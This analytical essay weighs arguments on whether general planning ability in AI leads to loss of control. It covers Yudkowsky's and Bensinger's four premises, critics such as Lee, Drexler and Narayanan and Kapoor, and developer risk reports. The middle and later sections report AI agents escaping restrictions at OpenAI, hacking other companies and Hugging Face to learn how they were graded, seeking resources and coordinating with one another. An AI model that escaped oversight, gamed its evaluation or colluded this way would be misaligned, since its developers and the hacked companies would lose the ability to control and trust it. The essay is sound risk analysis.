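In politics and business, a planner often can't run the decisive experiment. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) apply this limit to AI in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They accept that AI systems may far exceed people at tasks with a short horizon and clear feedback, such as writing code. Over longer periods, they argue, extra intelligence has diminishing returns because the world is so unpredictable. They add that people could use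 AI for the short-term tasks while setting the strategy themselves, so an independent AI would have only a small advantage over them.

In chaotic systems such as the weather, more precise measurement can bring diminishing returns. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If a forecaster measures the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely, the error takes about ten doublings to grow back to its original size, so the forecast reaches about 20 days further ahead. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

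Barak and Edelman also doubt that the best human strategists are unusually intelligent. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) compared Swedish chief executives with other men, using tests they had all taken for military service. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, which is good but hardly exceptional. This is only weak evidence about AI, because companies choose their leaders for many other qualities and the range of human ability may be narrow compared with what a machine could reach.

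A stronger objection is that a planner can benefit from being slightly better than its rivals without foreseeing the future. Professional poker players can't predict the next card, but they win over many hands. A planner that wins 51 percent of its bets has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets of equal size, but only about a 53 percent chance after 11.

Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore convincing for goals that depend on a few large events, such as a war or a constitutional crisis, but much less so where a planner can make thousands of small attempts and keep its gains, as in trading, fraud or fundraising.

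### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits performance in these fields and that skilled people have almost reached that limit. In chess, by contrast, computers surpassed people by a wide margin because human players were far from the limit of what is possible.

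Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that their AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

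So the best human persuaders were well short of the limit. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes in stated opinion, because donating costs people money. The experiment still doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because someone who gives to a good cause may be glad to have done so. Persuading a bank employee to hand over a password would be a closer test.

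Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied slower, less visible influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

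The difference may be mostly due to exposure, since a hidden persuader has few chances to influence people on a subject that seldom comes up. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy might have had more effect, but with a greater risk of being noticed. For now, open persuasion is the effective method. This makes secret mass manipulation look harder than many people feared, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that openly asks for something and gives good reasons.

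Neither experiment tests the prediction about forecasting. The Active Site trial does show how badly informed people can misjudge even a single eight-week study.

### Ways around the obstacles

People who worry about general ability reply that a capable AI would read, hire people, run many trials at once and use automated laboratories, rather than rely on thinking alone. The evidence for these four options varies widely.

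Reading has the most support as a way to gain missing domain knowledge. Models trained on data with a subject filtered out could still use the missing facts when the prompt included them, and novices with a language model matched virologists on written tasks. The Active Site trial shows the limits of reading, since both groups could consult all the public literature.

An AI could plausibly hire people to help it, but this is largely untested. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4, with help from researchers, got an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Recruiting a skilled scientist for a secret project is far harder. The fundraising result suggests that an AI could be good at asking for help, but Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and still failed, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on organisation would predict. Scientists can also turn to an AI for help. CBS News' *Anthropic says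 it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Such scientists already have laboratory skills, so a trial with novices is a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

Running trials in parallel saves time when the trials don't depend on each other. If one of 1,000 recipes works and each takes a week to test, a single bench needs almost ten years on average, while 1,000 benches need a week. But if a procedure has ten week-long stages, and each must succeed before the next can begin, it takes at least ten weeks however many benches there are. Software and online persuasion are well suited to parallel trials. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD used about a thousand runs, and a chatbot can try different arguments on thousands of people in an afternoon,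 but a national election can't be rerun to test different strategies.

Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes robots and AI that already run experiments around the clock, on everything from batteries to cancer therapies, and doubts about whether they can be trusted to get the work right. Robots could replace skilled workers in procedures that somebody has already made routine, and this weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. The effect on ordinary research is still modest. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which finds that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

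## Does general planning ability lead to loss of control?

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Their colleague Rob Bensinger gives a short version of the case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He later set it out more formally in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, so that critics could identify the premises they dispute.

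The part of the case that concerns planning needs four premises:

1. Planning in different fields rests largely on one general ability.
2. That ability includes acquiring whatever knowledge is missing.
3. A capable system could acquire the knowledge faster than people could respond.
4. The plans it then made would succeed even if people tried to stop them.

Premises 1 and 2 are only about ability. Premises 3 and 4 also depend on a system's access to computers, money, people and equipment, and on how closely anyone is watching it. None of the four implies that a system would have a reason to act against people, so the argument also needs an assumption about the system's goals.

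If someone gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. Yudkowsky would reject this way of counting. Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger quotes, explains that critics think disaster requires several things all to happen, whereas Yudkowsky thinks this is true of human survival. The premises are also not independent. For example, a system that mastered an unfamiliar field in a day would be evidence for both premise 2 and premise 3.

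### A few insights or a mass of content?

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about what makes an intelligent system powerful. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to produce a system that was good at almost everything and could then improve itself. He pointed out that human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans build laboratories. A fairly small change in design seemed to him to have made all of science possible at once. Hanson thought the change had mainly given humans a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge by passing it on. He thought most of a system's power comes from a huge stock of particular tools, facts and skills that no single insight can replace, and he admired Lenat's Cyc project for focusing on this kind of content.

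If general planning ability is enough to make an AI system dangerous, the danger could arrive suddenly, because an insight into planning could put one group, or one machine, far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. Domain knowledge builds up slowly and many people own pieces of it, so a single project would be unlikely to get that far ahead if the danger depends on such knowledge.

The two returned to the dispute after AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his side. "Foom" is his word for a sudden jump in AI ability. Go players had spent centuries working out opening sequences and tactics and teaching them to children, but the program used none of this and played better. He concluded that the need for accumulated knowledge, which was supposed to prevent a sudden jump, had not prevented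 one in Go.

Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that these tools had never produced anything like general intelligence. One more such tool, however good, is little evidence of how many tools a broad system needs. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the broadest existing systems.

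Large language models are now the obvious systems to examine. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's essay that much of it applied again, because a simple, standard network with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without any extra training for their tasks. GPT-3 is a better answer to Hanson than AlphaGo Zero was, because it was broad. But Hanson's supporters can reply that the simple network can do little until it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and that several companies have built similar models within months of one another. I think Yudkowsky was right that the design is simple and Hanson was right that the content matters, but the content proved easy to collect in bulk, so it is less of an obstacle than Hanson's argument requires.

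### Are humans general?

Bensinger's evidence for premise 1 is that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory although evolution never selected them for either. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that this makes humans general. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that easily beats him, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. On their account, humans adapt superbly to the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for and poorly to tasks outside it.

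Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have very little of these, so people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They add that planning is intractable in the worst case, even when the planner knows exactly what each action does. A planner that limits itself to certain environments and goals can use their structure to avoid the worst cases.

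They are probably right about humans, but premise 1 doesn't require a planner that can handle every possible problem. The fields that matter for control, such as engineering, computer security and persuasion, lie inside the human sliver, and a planner at least as broad as a person would cover them. The Carlsen example supports the other side, since it shows how far a machine can surpass the best human. Bensinger makes the same observation when he argues that AI will quickly overtake scientists once it can do science at all.

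Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that quickly learns to exceed people at any task people can do. Such a system would come close to satisfying premises 2 and 3. The protection in their proposal comes from the advice to build separate specialists and have engineers connect them, so that one system folds proteins and another folds laundry. No single component would then have every skill it needed to escape. But companies would have to choose this design, and the most capable public models are general.

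*The bullseye framework* gives a more practical reason to doubt premise 1. Training removes the flaws that hurt an AI in its main work but leaves other flaws in place, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never harmed his chess. An AI should therefore be especially flawed at things nobody built it for, such as taking over the planet. One reply is that nobody needs to train an AI specifically for takeover, because developers already want systems that plan strategy, get people to do things, control machinery and understand computer security, which are most of the skills a takeover would require.

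### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler distinguished two meanings of intelligence: the ability to learn and competence at a task. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if the child can't yet do much, and call an expert intelligent for performing well, even if the expert has stopped learning. Drexler pointed out that AI developers routinely separate the two by running a learning process, stopping it, and then using the resulting competence. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services with bounded tasks, including services that develop other services, rather than one agent that learned everything.

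If Drexler is right, premise 2 could be false even though premise 1 is true. A company could own a superb planner for shipping fleets that had no way of becoming as good at planning anything else. The same training process might be able to produce a system that can hack, but only if somebody ran it for that purpose.

Drexler's distinction was much clearer in 2019 than it is now. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, yet GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 while playing them. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the distinction to reject premise 2, although the games were small and a profession requires learning far more.

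The distinction still has a practical use. A model loses what it learns during a task unless the surrounding software saves it, so overseers can read the saved notes, limit their size or erase them. They can also deny the model a search engine. Drexler's idea is now partly about access, because whether the system can go on learning depends on what its operators connect it to.

### Slow knowledge

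In 2023 the journalist Timothy Lee made the best-known argument against premise 3 that does not depend on doubts about AI progress. He argued that chess gives people the wrong idea of what intelligence can do, because everything that matters in chess is on the board, while useful knowledge about the world is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. Some of this knowledge is tacit. An AI could ask people for it, but employees who all received unusually specific questions from the same stranger would soon tell each other about them.

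Lee also stressed the need for physical tests. A million AI engineers thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flew. Simulations can't replace these tests, because every simulation leaves things out and only a test can show whether they matter.

Lee's critics answer that stored results can replace many tests. Engineers can get a new skyscraper design right the first time, without building trial versions, because earlier engineers recorded how steel and concrete behave. An AI would have the same records, and it could still run some experiments, as long as it didn't need too many.

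An AI system could also work in parallel. Bensinger notes that developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten to run, the same chips can later run 10,000 copies. Those copies could read and ask questions in 10,000 places at once, though they could not make a cell culture grow faster.

Lee's argument is therefore strong in some fields and weak in others. The Astra models learned their way around an unfamiliar network in hours, but a laboratory procedure with ten one-week stages takes ten weeks no matter who runs it. A takeover plan would face delays like that if it needed new biology or new factories, but not if it needed only software and persuasion.

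### How quickly do people respond?

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence about the human side of the speed comparison in Premise 3. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking out of their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. Large waves of online activity followed in June, and in July the agents started hacking other companies. By its account, OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and an outside investigation in August found that it was considerably worse than the first announcements had suggested.

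In the most prominent case, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test. Public disclosure came more than two months after the first breakouts. An attacker that needs a few hours per network can break into many networks in that time.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, instead see the incidents as fitting their expectation that dangers will emerge gradually enough for people to deal with them. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and their behaviour became public while they were still far from able to cause serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan add that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. People did eventually respond. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI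 and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

Kapoor and Narayanan also changed their minds on two points. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they had underestimated how fast AI could advance in a field such as computer security because they had paid too little attention to how unevenly it improves. The first point matters more here because a gradual warning protects people only if they use the time it gives them, and in this case the company best placed to see the problem was slow to act.

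The time between clumsy agents and competent ones may also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

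### Winning against opposition

Yudkowsky often compares a conflict with superhuman AI to a game against a much stronger chess program. Anyone can predict that the program will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. This is a fair point about prediction. A sceptic may ask exactly how an AI would win, but a weaker player cannot answer that question even when sure to lose.

Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, but Lee's second main argument is that an AI would start at a disadvantage, like a chess program playing without its queen. A strong program can still beat most amateurs that way, but it will usually lose to a grandmaster who has time to think. Lee argues that power depends on money, factories, allies and trust at least as much as on intelligence, and people already have all of those. They would also have AI systems of their own. Lee expects many competing systems in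 an economy fairly like today's, not one machine that outwits everybody. Barak and Edelman's argument about diminishing returns supports the same conclusion.

An AI could get some of these resources by asking. The AI that raised almost three times as much in donations as professional canvassers had no friends or reputation to draw on. People are also giving agents resources, since agents are more useful when they can spend money and run software. An AI may therefore have overcome its resource disadvantage before any conflict begins. Friendly AI systems help only if they stay friendly. The agents that escaped at OpenAI coordinated with one another, which is a reason to doubt that one AI will reliably report another.

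Current systems are unreliable, which matters more than any of this. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably protects people from a takeover for now. Small errors ruin long plans, as they do long cyberattacks. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, an agent completes a 500-step plan less than 1 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent, and it completes the same plan 61 percent of the time. The agent only has to get better at checking its own work, with no change in its knowledge or strategy. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to stay open forever, and this arithmetic suggests it could close abruptly. The calculation leaves out people trying to stop the agent, who can also act during those 500 steps.

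### Dangerous plans

Even a system that could defeat everyone might have no inclination to try. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the standard argument has to assume that superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals, perhaps because goal-directed systems are commercially valuable, and that the outcomes they want are about as bad for people as an empty universe. A system's ability to plan doesn't establish either assumption.

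Bensinger has an argument that would make bad intentions almost irrelevant. He takes a very hard goal, such as a fast working copy of a human brain in software, and imagines every plan that anyone could write down. Draw one at random, with shorter plans more likely, from among those that would succeed. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever wrote it, for three reasons:

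- To reach such a goal, the plan has to build up knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost regardless of what the goal is.
- People's bodies, food and land are resources, and people might interfere or build a rival AI, so they are also threats.

The danger therefore comes from the plan. A planner would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing towards people, or if it only printed the plan for somebody else to carry out.

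How convincing this argument is depends on how plans are randomly drawn. Suppose that each extra bit of length halves a plan's probability, as with the programs in AIXI's prior, and that an instruction to leave people unharmed adds 20 bits. Careless plans are then about a million times as likely as careful ones. But instructions for seizing the world's resources also add length. If they add 30 bits, and a modest plan without them would also work, the modest plan is about a billion times as likely. Bensinger's argument works only if modest plans nearly always fail when the goal is hard enough. A plan could also be very short if it consisted only of building a more capable AI and giving it the goal, which leaves open whether that AI's plan would be safe.

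No real planner draws plans this way. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the conclusion depends on the distribution, and a language model's plans come from a very different one, because the model learned from human writing and was then trained by its developers on human judgements. Bensinger expects this to help less than it seems. He argues that a system can become good at imitating people without working like a person inside, and that new science would take it beyond anything it had met in training. He may be right, but that is a claim about what training produces. The argument about plans still depends on an assumption about goals, which it makes through its choice of distribution.

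Results so far are mixed. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture and the one that proved the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance achieved extremely hard goals without seizing anything, though a proof needs few resources beyond computing. OpenAI's agents had a much more ordinary goal, a good score on a test, but they sought internet access and other resources to achieve it. Bensinger would predict this behavior, which didn't require anyone to make the agents hostile to Hugging Face.

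### What kept risk low in July 2026

Developers' own assessments now treat ability, goals and access separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If a model did have pervasive bad goals that nobody knew about, the report considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

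Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess that catastrophic risk from the models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

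This judgement helps the sceptics in the short run, because it means the argument did not yet apply to some of the world's most capable models. But it should worry them in the longer run. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, people were safe because the models' abilities were limited, and developers spend most of their money on increasing those abilities. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its report. It would also be hard to rely on models having good goals instead. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests companies use.

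### What would change minds

Each premise makes predictions that could embarrass one side or the other.

| Assumption | Supporters should give ground if | Sceptics should give ground if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One general ability | models keep improving at mathematics and software but stay poor at choosing laboratory experiments | a model with no practice at attacks exploits software as well as Mythos 5, which Opus 5 did not |
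| 2. It includes acquiring knowledge | a leading model trained without one science can't learn it from a library | such a model becomes competent by reading, where the small filtered models only looked up facts |
| 3. Faster than people respond | new biology still takes years of experiments with the best AI available | AI cuts the number of experiments as sharply as Astra cut the number of moves in new games |
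| 4. Success against opposition | alert defenders keep out the models that took over the unwatched Zero Energy network | the models beat defenders who are watching and have AI of their own |
| Goals and access | agents with wide access leave their restrictions alone for years, even when breaking them would pay | agents keep seeking resources after developers have trained them not to |

The test of premise 4 would be the easiest to run, because the AI Security Institute already has the network and the models, though it would need to add a security team. Testing premise 2 would require a second training run at the scale of a leading model. The test in the last row would require years of observation, during which the agents would have the access in question.
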